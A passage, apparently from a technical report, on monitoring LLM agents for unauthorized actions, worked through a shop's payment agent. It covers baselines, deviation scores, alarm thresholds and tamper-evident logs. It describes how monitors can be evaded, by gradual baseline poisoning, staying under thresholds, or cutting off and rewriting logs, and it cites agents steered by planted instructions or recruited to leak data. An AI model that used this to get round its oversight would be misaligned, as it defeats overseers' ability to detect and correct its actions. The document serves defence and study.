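Another test used an agent that a technology company runs to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers planted instructions that, for example, made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. The system caught 132 of 140 such changes, but Liu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test.

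These results are good evidence for agents that follow a fixed procedure, as all three did, but weaker evidence for agents whose work changes. Abbasi and colleagues note that about half the runs in the TraceAegis test were attacks, and that the test did not include changed conditions or a second benchmark. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) adds that the method requires labelled templates for each scenario.

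A baseline can also include where the details of an action came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one, and blocks actions that don't fit known legitimate runs. For the shop, a payment would look normal if the recipient came from a supplier's invoice, but not if it came from an unknown web page.

Reading every run with a language model takes a lot of compute, so some systems combine the two kinds of baseline. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes statistical detectors that use little compute to select unusual sessions, a second layer that reasons about those sessions, and a third that examines individual tool calls. The overview gives no detection rates. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly separates detectors that use behavioural or structural signals from monitors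 that interpret a run in light of its goal.

### Whether an agent's behaviour ever settles

Every baseline assumes that future behaviour will resemble past behaviour. There is good reason to doubt this for agents, because they respond to how a request is worded and may act differently even when the wording stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. At the lower rate, 43% of repeated 20-step tasks would differ in at least one step if the steps were independent, but in practice each result influences what the agent does next.

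Many agents also exist only briefly. A helper agent that makes three payments and stops has no 24-hour history, let alone a 90-day one. Agents that last longer change with each release, and the change can be hard to see from outside. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If agents change faster than anyone can collect data about them, their baselines will always be out of date.

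The usual solution is to compare an agent's behaviour with that of similar agents doing similar tasks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running a system repeatedly on the same task, with the same model version, configuration, tools and starting memory, to see how much its results normally vary. Test runs of the same version on the same job can therefore provide a baseline for a short-lived helper before it starts. Analysts can also choose features that barely depend on wording. For example, the shop's agent should make one payment per invoice, however it reads and answers emails. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that agents are in some respects more predictable than people because they work towards programmed objectives.

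Dividing the data this way leaves fewer calls in each part. If the 200 calls in the smoothing example come from three versions and five task types, each of the 15 combinations has about 13 calls. The unused refund tool then gets a probability of 1/24, or 4.2%, and a first refund no longer stands out. Test runs can supply more data, but only for tasks the operator thought to test.

Sharif requires signed events for changes to code, dependencies or the model. These help with new releases, because a sudden shift in behaviour without a signed event is suspicious. *Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and requires the operator to suspend an agent after a model change, discard its old baseline and build a new one before it returns to work. This is slow, but a monitor that keeps the old baseline may raise false alarms or, worse, miss unauthorized actions.

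Both approaches depend on the operator knowing about the change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment with the same procedure and the same dated version of GPT-4o, and found an effect that was strong in May 2026 but absent from all eight runs in June. The study concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation. This is one case and the cause is inferred, but an operator could not have signed an event for a change that the provider never announced. A signed event can also mislead, because if the operator unknowingly installs a malicious dependency, the log will contain a valid explanation for the shift in behaviour that follows.

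Comparing similar agents can help explain unannounced changes in behaviour. If one of 20 similar helpers starts behaving differently, the cause probably lies with that helper or its task. If all 20 change at once, a model update is a likely explanation, but so is a malicious document that all of them read. The same problem can affect every agent that shares a model and data sources, so similar behaviour across them doesn't show that the behaviour is normal. The shop has only one payment agent, so it can't use this method unless it can compare that agent with similar ones elsewhere.

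Normal variation is hardest to separate from a real change in general-purpose assistants, because their tasks and tools change constantly. An analyst has a reasonable chance of telling the two apart for an agent with one narrow job, such as paying invoices, as long as somebody rebuilds the baseline after each release.

### How gradual change corrupts a baseline

A baseline that updates itself can shift to include behaviour that would once have been flagged. This can happen when an attacker changes the agent's behaviour in small steps, which Sharif calls baseline poisoning, or when an ordinary fault grows slowly.

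Suppose the shop's average payment starts at $40 and rises by 1% a day. After 90 days it is $98, still well within the $200 limit, so the check against the grant finds nothing wrong. The three possible references give very different pictures:

| Reference | Average payment | Day 90 is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | $97 | 1% |
| The previous 90 days | $64 | 52% |
| A copy frozen on day 0 | $40 | 145% |

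The long window shows a trend that the short one hides, so Sharif treats a large gap between the two baselines as a signal in itself. But a moving 90-day window also absorbs the trend, only more slowly. The draft doesn't specify whether its long window moves, so it is worth keeping a frozen copy of the baseline as well.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated an agent that gradually moved from mostly safe tools to riskier ones without ever using a forbidden one. A detector that kept updating its reference reached a peak score of 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the new behaviour entered its history. A second measure, with a reference frozen after the first 50 steps, passed its alarm level of 0.20 about 200 steps after the change began and ended at 0.217. The two scores cannot be compared directly because they use different formulas, and the updating detector still registered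 a deviation at the end. The simulation, which did not involve a live language model, supports the narrower point that an updating reference becomes less sensitive to a change that persists.

A frozen copy, by contrast, goes out of date as legitimate work changes. Prices rise, the shop adds suppliers, and eventually every ordinary day looks unusual. Dar raises the same concern about applying old categories to new data. Once the copy is out of date, the operator has to approve a new reference, ideally after checking the actions taken since the old one against the grants. The operator also has to keep the old reference so that later investigators can measure the whole change.

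Structural baselines need the same care. In TraceAegis, new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones, so one malicious run in the training data can make its path permanently acceptable. We don't know how often any of these precautions would catch a slow attack. Among the benchmarks surveyed up to April 2026, Chu found none that tests threats that build up across sessions.

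## Measuring deviations and setting the alarm threshold

An analyst measures how far logged behaviour departs from the baseline, combines the measurements into a deviation score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The results are easy to overinterpret because an agent's calls usually depend on each other and unauthorized calls are rare.

### Five deviation factors

A deviation factor is a measure of one way behaviour differs from the baseline. The table applies five common factors to the burst of 12 March and to the 40 payments of $190 that the owner had allowed before a sale. It uses the baseline figures from Sharif's example: eight log entries a minute, 40% of them payments, and 95% of payments by the usual route.

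| Factor | Formula | Burst: 15 entries in 30 seconds | Sale: 40 entries in 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the expected rate | x / μ | 15 / 4 = 3.75 | 40 / 16 = 2.5 |
| Tail probability (Poisson) | Σ e^(−μ) μ^k / k!, for all k ≥ x | 0.00002 | 0.0000003 |
| Standard score | (x − μ) / σ | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Surprisal of the route | −log₂ p | 4.3 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Divergence of the mix | Σ P(i) log₂ (P(i) / Q(i)) | 1.3 bits | 1.3 bits |

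Here *x* is the number of entries in the period, *μ* is the expected number, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much such counts usually vary. The baseline probability of a choice is *p*. The share of tool or category *i* is *P(i)* in the period and *Q(i)* in the baseline.

The ratio is the easiest measure to explain, but it ignores the length of the period. Three entries in six seconds also give a ratio of 3.75, although an ordinary agent would log at least that many in about one of every 21 six-second periods.

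The tail probability takes the length into account. It is the chance of at least 15 entries in a half-minute when the average is 4, assuming that entries arrive independently and at a steady rate. Here it is 0.00002. Even at that probability, an agent with nothing wrong would produce such a count about once in 52 working days, because an eight-hour day contains 960 half-minutes.

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so 15 entries are 5.5 standard deviations above an average of 4. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a count at least that high would be about 1 in 50 million. The Poisson probability is about 1 in 50,000, a thousand times higher, because the Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail.

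Standard scores work better for payment amounts, if the analyst takes logarithms first. Sharif describes the amounts as log-normal around $40 but gives no spread. If two-thirds of payments fall between $24 and $66, a $5,000 payment scores 9.7 and a $190 payment scores 3.1. If two-thirds fall between $15 and $109 instead, the same payments score 4.8 and 1.6.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a single choice is, and each extra bit means the choice was half as likely. The refund tool from the smoothing example, with its probability of 1/211, would have a surprisal of 7.7 bits. The unusual route's 4.3 bits correspond to a probability of 1 in 20, which is not rare for a busy agent. If an agent made 1,536 payments a day and sent 5% of them by unusual routes, an alarm based on the route alone would go off about 77 times a day.

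The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the table compares two whole mixes. Every entry in the burst was a payment, so the sum reduces to log₂(1/0.4). A single payment gives the same value, so the value means little without the number of entries. The divergence also becomes infinite when the agent uses a tool with a baseline probability of zero, which is another reason for smoothing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each mix with the average of the two. It stays between 0 and 1 bit, and is 0.40 bits for the burst.

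The tail probability and standard score make the permitted sale payments look more unusual than the burst, and the divergence is the same for both. Only the ratio, the route and the amount make the burst look more unusual.

### Fixing the weights in advance

Sharif's score for a single event is a weighted combination of factors, in its simplest form the sum *S = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …*, where each factor *d* runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. A score of 1 represents the largest deviation seen during the baseline window, so the scale depends on what that window contains. If it includes the sale payments, with their standard score of 6.0, the burst's 5.5 becomes 0.92. If it doesn't, the burst probably exceeds anything in the window and gets a 1, as would a burst ten times as large.

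The draft lets each operator choose the weights. Suppose the shop uses three factors (rate, mix and route) and sets the alarm at 0.7. With rounded values, the burst gets 1 on all three, and the sale payments get 1, 1 and 0. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give the sale payments a score of 0.8, which triggers an alarm. Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give them 0.4, which does not. Either set is defensible, so an analyst who chose the weights after seeing the payments could decide whether to flag them.

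Sharif's draft requires operators to publish the weights to the people who receive the alerts, for auditing. It forbids revealing thresholds to agents, and revealing either thresholds or weights to unauthenticated parties. It also recommends making thresholds partly random. These measures make it harder for an attacker to stay just below the limit. If thresholds are partly random, an investigator can reproduce an alarm only if somebody recorded the threshold in force at the time. To keep its settings secret but auditable, the shop could give an outsider a hash of the file containing the weights, scales and threshold settings before monitoring starts, then disclose the file if someone disputes a finding.

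### Why multiplying the figures overstates the case

An analyst can turn each figure for the burst into a probability. Fifteen payments in a row have a probability of 0.4¹⁵, and fifteen uses of an uncommon route have a probability of 0.05¹⁵. Multiplying both by the 0.00002 for the rate, which treats the three as independent, gives about 6 in 10³¹, or 100 bits.

This calculation treats each call as an independent decision. A single cause probably produced all 15, such as a planted instruction or a failure at the card processor that made the agent retry by another route. Once the agent has switched routes, the next 14 calls add little information, so the route contributes closer to 4.3 bits than 65. The factors also overlap, because a run of payments raises both the event rate and the share of events that are payments.

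The rate figure is unreliable even on its own, because agents tend to work through a task quickly and then wait. If half-minute counts still average 4 but follow a geometric distribution, which has a much longer tail than the Poisson, the chance of 15 or more is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. Counts that high would occur about 34 times a day. The Poisson distribution with the same average gives a probability about 1,800 times smaller.

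*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured this kind of clustering. It tested a probe, a small classifier that usually reads a model's internal activations, on agents that another party tries to recruit to leak information. If the probe had flagged calls independently at its nominal rate of 5%, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one flag. Only 59% actually did, because flags tended to fall in the same episodes.

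It is safer to treat the 15 calls as one episode and compare its combined score with the scores of past half-minutes. The shop's 90-day window contains about 62,000 half-minutes of business time. If six of them scored at least as high as this episode, such a score occurs about once in 10,000 half-minutes, even if multiplying the calls' separate probabilities gives a much smaller number.

### Why most alarms can be false

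The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common unauthorized actions are. Bayes' theorem gives it as:

> P(unauthorized | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here *π* is the share of actions that are unauthorized, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of authorized actions that trigger an alarm. A company running 26 agents as busy as the shop's would log about 100,000 actions a day. If 10 of these are unauthorized and the monitor detects 90% of them, the results are:

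| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A higher detection rate hardly changes this. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 99% of the alarms would still be false even if the monitor caught all 10.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the base-rate argument to computer security. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small network that produces a million audit records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be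 real.

Axelsson also cited studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Nobody had run such an experiment in computer security. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still did not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

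Axelsson acknowledged that the calculation fits some cases less well. An intruder who takes over an account may leave many suspicious events, and the monitor needs to catch only one. In the shop's burst, the monitor has 15 chances, though they are far from independent.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unauthorized actions. The probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* caught 82% of leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. At a stricter threshold, it caught 21% and flagged 0.1%. If 10 of 100,000 calls were leaks, the looser threshold would raise about 5,500 alarms, about 8 of them real, and the stricter one would raise about 100, with 2 of them real.

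An operator can set the threshold without examples of unauthorized behaviour by scoring normal traffic and choosing how much of it to flag. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) sets its threshold this way and recommends starting from the number of alerts staff can handle. If agents take 100,000 actions a day and staff can investigate 20 alerts, the false-alarm rate needs to be about 0.02%.

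Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of normal data. If a detector raises no alarm on *n* independent normal actions, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.01% therefore takes 30,000 actions, or eight working days of the shop's log, and longer if actions come in clusters. The 300 normal runs in each TraceAegis test by Liu and colleagues were too few to show a rate below 1%, even with no false alarms.

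The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. A response is worth its cost when *P × L > c*, where *P* is the chance that the alarm is correct, *L* the loss the response would prevent and *c* the cost of responding. If an unauthorized payment loses $5,000 and a check costs $10, checking is worthwhile when more than 0.2% of alarms are correct. Even the monitor with 1,000 false alarms a day meets this condition, as long as somebody keeps reading the alerts. If the alarm instead stops the agent and each stop costs $500 in late orders, at least 10% of alarms have to be correct, which requires the lowest false-alarm rate in the table above.

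*RESCUE* (2026) measured this mismatch for models that control robots. In one test, a monitor designed for a 5% false-alarm rate detected 88% of failures. Given the drawbacks of the intervention that followed each alarm, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was 1.01%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. With a second model, the highest acceptable rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. The same calculation applies to payment agents and wherever else an alarm interrupts useful work.

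An operator can also use several levels of response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. In the shop, one odd payment could go into a queue for review, while a third odd payment within a minute could pause the agent.

### Error rates measured on agents

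Published detectors have used different data and measures, so their scores are hard to rank. Comparing each detector with a trivial rule is more informative. For false-alarm rates, the natural comparison is an alarm that goes off at random, which flags attacks and normal runs at the same rate.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and flagged 66.7% of benign data. An alarm that fired at random at that rate would catch two-thirds of attacks. The paper also cites a detector that used 16 features of each trace and detected up to 98% of failures. That figure means little without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything detects 100% of failures. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors, which compare recorded traces with written rules, that caught most attacks but also fired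 on 29.3% of benign runs.

The probe for leaking agents caught 31 of 38 leaking calls by the model Qwen3-32B, while flagging the same number of calls at random would have caught about two. Of the calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks, but that share would be far lower where leaks are rarer than in the test.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, tends to be higher when more of the test runs are bad. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, detectors reached a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on airline and retail tasks, but 144 of the 165 runs had failed, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 0.87. According to the paper, no real deployment fails so often. If one run in 100 failed, a detector at the paper's main setting, a 10% false-alarm rate, would be right in only 9% of its alarms, even if it caught every failure.

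The F1 score depends partly on precision, so it has the same weakness. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.904 and a lift of 1.02 for a rule-based monitor on runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. Lift is normally the precision of the alarms divided by the share of bad runs overall, so these alarms were barely more accurate than a random choice of runs. On airline tasks the F1 was lower, at 0.776, but the lift was higher, at 1.27. On the TraceAegis tests, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667, well below the scores that Liu and colleagues reported.

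*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors against simple rules on recorded runs of coding tasks (SWE-Gym) and customer-service tasks (tau-bench). It measured the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Coding, 376 runs | Customer service, 660 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | 0.483 | 0.498 |
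| Linear model of run size and event counts | 0.663 | 0.619 |
| General-purpose anomaly detector | 0.765 | 0.555 |
| Model using the full set of structural features | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The anomaly detector did worse than simple counts on the customer-service tasks. It did better on the coding tasks, but failed runs there were generally shorter, and a linear model captures that pattern poorly. Adding information on how steps depend on each other changed the result by +0.147 when Zhao and colleagues used a linear model of size and counts, but by −0.005 when they used a more flexible one. Most of the apparent benefit of this information on the coding tasks therefore came from comparing against the linear model. The labels in all these runs mark failed tasks, not unauthorized actions, and an agent can complete its task while exceeding its authority.

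Language models that read the record have similar limits. *CatchBench* asked 11 models to find the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs. GPT-5.5 was right in 45.2% of runs, compared with 15.9% for a rule based only on a step's position and 11.9% for guessing. Two small models did worse than the position rule. In separate repeated tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. These models had the information that each run had failed, which a reviewer of live traffic would lack.

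Reviewers do better with a narrower question. Toruk tested four models on 459 prepared security items, such as a form entry that might contain an attack, and gave them a scanner designed to be right only about 40% to 55% of the time. The models judged between 87% and 97% of the items correctly. But deciding whether one suspicious text is safe is easier than finding an unauthorized payment in a day's log.

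Little is known about how far these figures carry over to another deployment. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed 11 works on detecting compromised or anomalous agents. Six did not test a detector across benchmarks or within the target setting, and the other five did so only in part. Three of the 11 did not test under changed conditions.

### When flagging everything does almost as well

*CatchBench* also tested rules that flag permissions an agent's configuration grants but its task does not need, before the agent runs. The test used 1,187 configurations from six sources. The table gives F1 scores for a combination of five rules based on published security guidance and for a rule that flags every permission.

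| Source | Flag everything | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| injecagent | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| sweagent | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All sources | 0.601 | 0.654 |

On two sources, mcp and sweagent, the combined rules scored slightly lower than flagging everything. The high score on injecagent is weak evidence because every configuration there lists the needed tool first. A rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest, without reading any names or permissions, found all 510 excess permissions and raised no false alarms.

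Zhao reran this test and got the same output, which confirms the calculation. But Zhao also led the work on *CatchBench*, so the rerun isn't an independent check of the labels. The test also concerns configurations, not runs, so it doesn't measure the error rate for detecting what an agent did.

### Fixed rules and learned scores

A fixed rule defines in advance what triggers an alarm, while a learned score measures distance from past behaviour. Axelsson describes the same choice in older security systems. Rules find known violations quickly, but miss new ones and need regular updates. Learned anomaly detection can find new attacks and misuse that no rule covers, but it takes more computing and is vulnerable to baseline poisoning.

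The shop's agent shows how the methods differ. The speed rule in the table triggers an alarm when the agent makes more than eight payments in 30 seconds.

| Action | Check against the grant | Speed rule | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 calls of $5,000 on 12 March | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| 40 permitted payments before a sale | None | False alarm | Probably a false alarm |
| $40 payment after the grant expired | Alarm | None | None |
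| Second payment of the same $180 invoice | None | None | Probably none |

A rule against paying one invoice number twice would catch the last case, if somebody thought to write it and the log contained the number. Sharif requires monitors to support rules on payment speed, changes of route, concentration on a few recipients and failed payments, among others, so an operator would have a starting point. Checking a rule takes almost no work, and anyone can repeat the check later. Most of the work is writing the rules and keeping the list of grants complete. A learned score needs clean data and a new baseline after each release, and its result is harder to explain to somebody who disputes it.

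Operators can combine the methods by running every action through the grant check and scoring what remains. They can also send flagged actions to a language model for review, as Google Cloud's layered service does. Suppose the monitor with 9 true and 1,000 false alarms passes them to a reviewer that recognises 90% of the unauthorized actions and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. About 8 true and 50 false alarms remain, so 14% are correct instead of 0.9%. Real gains may be smaller, because an authorized action that gets a suspicious score may also look suspicious to the reviewer. Google's service also runs asynchronously, after the agent has acted, so an alarm may come too late to stop a payment.

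### What an alarm establishes

An alarm on 12 March gives the owner a reason to look at the log. If the owner fixed the baseline, weights and threshold beforehand, the alarm shows that the logged entries differ from the baseline by a stated amount. If the Poisson model holds, the chance that an agent working normally would log so many entries is 0.00002. The chance that this agent was working normally is a different number, because it also depends on how often such bursts have innocent causes.

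The score doesn't show whether the cause was a planted instruction or a failed card processor, or whether any payment went through. In Sharif's example, the monitor recommends suspending the agent at this point. Suspension is a sensible precaution while the owner compares the calls with the grant and checks what the payment service received.

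## Checking whether stored records were altered

When the owner compares the 15 calls with the grant, they rely on log entries that have been in a file since 12 March. Anyone who could write to that file may have lowered an amount or removed a call. A hash chain makes such changes harder to hide, but someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain, so the owner also needs a signature or an anchor that this person can't replace.

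### A chain of three entries

Kodathala's gateway computes the hash of each entry from the previous hash, the sequence number and the entry itself:

> hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ canon(eᵢ))

*H* is the hash function SHA-256, *i* is the sequence number, *eᵢ* is the entry, and ‖ means joining the parts end to end. The canonical form, *canon(eᵢ)*, is a fixed way of writing an entry, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. Without it, two programs that write an amount as 5000 and 5000.0 would compute different hashes for the same payment.

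Suppose the burst of 12 March fills entries 502 to 516 of the shop's log. The table shows the entry before the burst and its first two calls. The four-digit hashes stand in for real ones.

| Number | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | $40 to a listed supplier | 9b20 | c47e |
| 502 | $5,000 to the new recipient | c47e | 1fa3 |
| 503 | $5,000 to the new recipient | 1fa3 | 86d5 |

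Somebody now wants entry 502 to read $50, or to disappear. Which check fails depends on how thorough that person is.

| Change to the log | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| New amount in entry 502 | Entry 502 now hashes to e09b, but the log gives 1fa3 |
| New amount and new hash in entry 502 | Entry 503 still gives 1fa3 as the previous hash |
| Entry 502 deleted | The numbers jump from 501 to 503, and the previous hash in 503 doesn't match |
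| New amount in entry 502, and new hashes from there to the end | None |

Kodathala's verifier recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. It distinguishes between a wrong hash, a wrong link and a gap in the numbering, which correspond to the failures in the table.

In the last case, the rebuilt chain is consistent. Entry 503 now has the hash 5c12 instead of 86d5, but nothing in the log shows the old hash. If the shop's accountant had received 86d5 on 12 March, the owner could recompute the chain up to entry 503 and see that the result no longer matches the accountant's copy. That copy is an anchor, and it works even though the accountant never saw the payments.

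Cutting off the end of a log takes even less effort. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, points out that the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. If somebody removes the last 15 entries, the remaining log is shorter but still valid. To detect this, the system's verifier can compare the log with a final hash and entry count stored elsewhere.

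*BioFirewall* also supports computing the chain with a secret key, so someone who can write to the file can't rebuild the chain without the key. An administrator who has both the key and write access can still rebuild it. In the released version, one administrator controls the log and the verifier, and the system doesn't operate an outside anchor. The chain therefore detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

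### Signatures and where the key is

Sharif's draft requires a digital signature on every event. The signature covers the time, the sequence number, the identifiers of the agent and its host, and a hash of the whole event, including the previous event's hash. Someone without the key can't change the amount in entry 502 or renumber the later entries to hide a deletion.

The protection depends on who can use the signing key. Sharif lets the host system sign on the agent's behalf if the entry names the host as the signer. If the key is stored on that host, an intruder who takes over the host can sign a new version of every old entry. Sharif recommends keeping keys in protected hardware or the operating system's key store. Protected hardware can stop an intruder from copying the key, but one who controls the host may still be able to use the hardware to sign altered entries.

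*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses signatures to fix a robot's mission and puts a record-type tag into each hash, so nobody can pass off a hash made for one purpose as one made for another. An organization that signs both grants and log entries with the same software would need the same precaution.

### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder who steals an ordinary signing key can forge entries from before the theft. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that protects those earlier entries with little computation. The earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps.

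The machine that writes the log shares a secret starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry *j*, it does the following:

1. It encrypts the entry with a key derived from Aⱼ and the type of entry.
2. It computes the chain hash Yⱼ from the previous chain hash, the encrypted entry and its type.
3. It computes an authentication code, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). Only somebody with the key Aⱼ can produce this code.
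4. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and irretrievably destroys Aⱼ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the shop's machine just after entry 516 and finds the key for entry 517. The intruder can compute every later key by hashing, but can't reverse the hash to get the key for entry 502. Without that key, the intruder can't read entry 502 or produce a valid code for a $50 version of it. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can derive every key and check the log.

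If the intruder takes over after the machine has written entry 516 but before it has replaced the key, that entry is unprotected. So is everything written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine records. Kelsey later made the point more generally in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), saying that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

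The intruder can also delete entries. The method only ensures that the trusted machine detects the deletion the next time it communicates with the logging machine. When the log closes normally, the logging machine writes a final entry and destroys the last key, so nobody can later shorten the log and forge a new final entry. A log without a final entry is suspicious, although a crash can also prevent that entry from being written.

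Schneier and Kelsey say that none of this is necessary when the first machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, because it can send each entry there immediately. A payment agent needs a connection to make payments, so the shop could probably send its entries this way. Changing the keys is more useful when an agent works offline for hours or when entries reach the outside copy in batches.

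The trusted machine has the same keys as the logging machine, so it could also forge entries. According to Kelsey's email, Jason Holt extended the idea to digital signatures. His version is better suited to a dispute in which one side distrusts whoever holds A₀.

### Checking part of a long log

To prove that an entry belongs to a hash chain, the operator has to supply every link between that entry and a hash the auditor trusts. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that this proof could take 800 MB for a random entry in a log of 80 million, compared with about 3 KB in their prototype.

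In a version of the Merkle tree, the logging program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. With four entries, the root covers two hashes, one for entries 1 and 2 and the other for entries 3 and 4. To prove that entry 3 is in the tree (an inclusion proof), the operator supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4 and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor combines them using the same hashing steps and checks whether the result equals the root.

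Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The shop would take about a year to write that many entries. Crosby and Wallach's proofs can contain up to twice as many hashes, because their tree keeps growing and each proof also includes a path to the tree's latest entry.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose an auditor has the root from when the log had three entries and later receives a root for seven. The operator supplies these five hashes:

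- entries 1 and 2 together
- entry 3
- entry 4
- entries 5 and 6 together
- entry 7

The auditor recomputes the old root from the hashes covering entries 1 to 3, and the new root from the hashes covering all five entries. If both match the recorded roots, the auditor knows that the first three entries are unchanged without having read them.

Somebody has to request these proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular root can change the entries under it undetected. The operator could also show one version of the log to the accountant and another to the bank, each with a valid root. The accountant and the bank can discover this only by comparing the roots they received, or by getting them from one public place.

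The tree can also store summaries. In a banking example, Crosby and Wallach record the largest transaction under each branch and include that figure in the hashes. The shop's accountant could then ask for every payment above $200. The operator would return those payments with a proof that the log contains no others above that amount, without disclosing the ordinary $40 payments. The proof covers only payments in the log, and it depends on whoever wrote each entry recording the right amount.

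### Which check catches which change

The table covers cases where the person changing the log can write to the file but can't use the signing key. In these cases, each signed entry contains its sequence number and the previous hash, as in Sharif's format, and the anchor is newer than the affected entries.

| Alteration | Sequence numbers | Hash chain | Signatures | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
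| Edit to an entry | Missed | Caught, unless the person rebuilds the chain | Caught | Caught |
| Deletion in the middle | Caught, unless the person renumbers the rest | Caught, unless the person rebuilds the chain | Caught | Caught |
| Cut-off end | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Full rewrite | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Omission at writing | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| False entry at writing | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

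Someone who can use the signing key can rewrite all the records and sign them again, so only the anchor can reveal the change. A suspect who is the operator normally has this access, because the operator owns the key.

Sequence numbers reveal a suppressed event, as Sharif expects, if the event disappears after the harness has numbered it, for example on the way to a central log server. If the harness never writes an entry, it doesn't use up a number, so no gap appears. An entry that is false when the harness writes it also passes this check, as in the test by Dai and colleagues.

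### How often to anchor

An anchor protects only the entries it covers. At the shop's average of eight entries a minute, an anchor every 10 minutes leaves up to 80 recent entries that an intruder can still rewrite. A burst could raise that number to about 91 if all 15 payment calls, which someone might most want to change, fell within one interval.

Anchoring more often narrows this gap, and so does anchoring selected entries immediately. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes anchoring routine messages in batches and high-impact events, such as tool calls that affect outside systems, immediately. The shop could anchor any payment above $200 as soon as the harness logs it. The record of the first $5,000 call would then be anchored within seconds, so changes to it would be detectable even if an intruder took over the machine a minute later.

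The operator can also delay an anchor on purpose to gain time to rewrite the records. Someone outside the team should check that anchors arrive on schedule and investigate any that are missing.

### Where to put the anchor

The usual options differ mainly in whom an outsider has to trust. Locked storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted before a set date. A transparency log is a public, append-only Merkle tree that outsiders can check for consistency. A timestamp authority signs a hash of the log together with the time, which also provides evidence of when the log existed. A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together.

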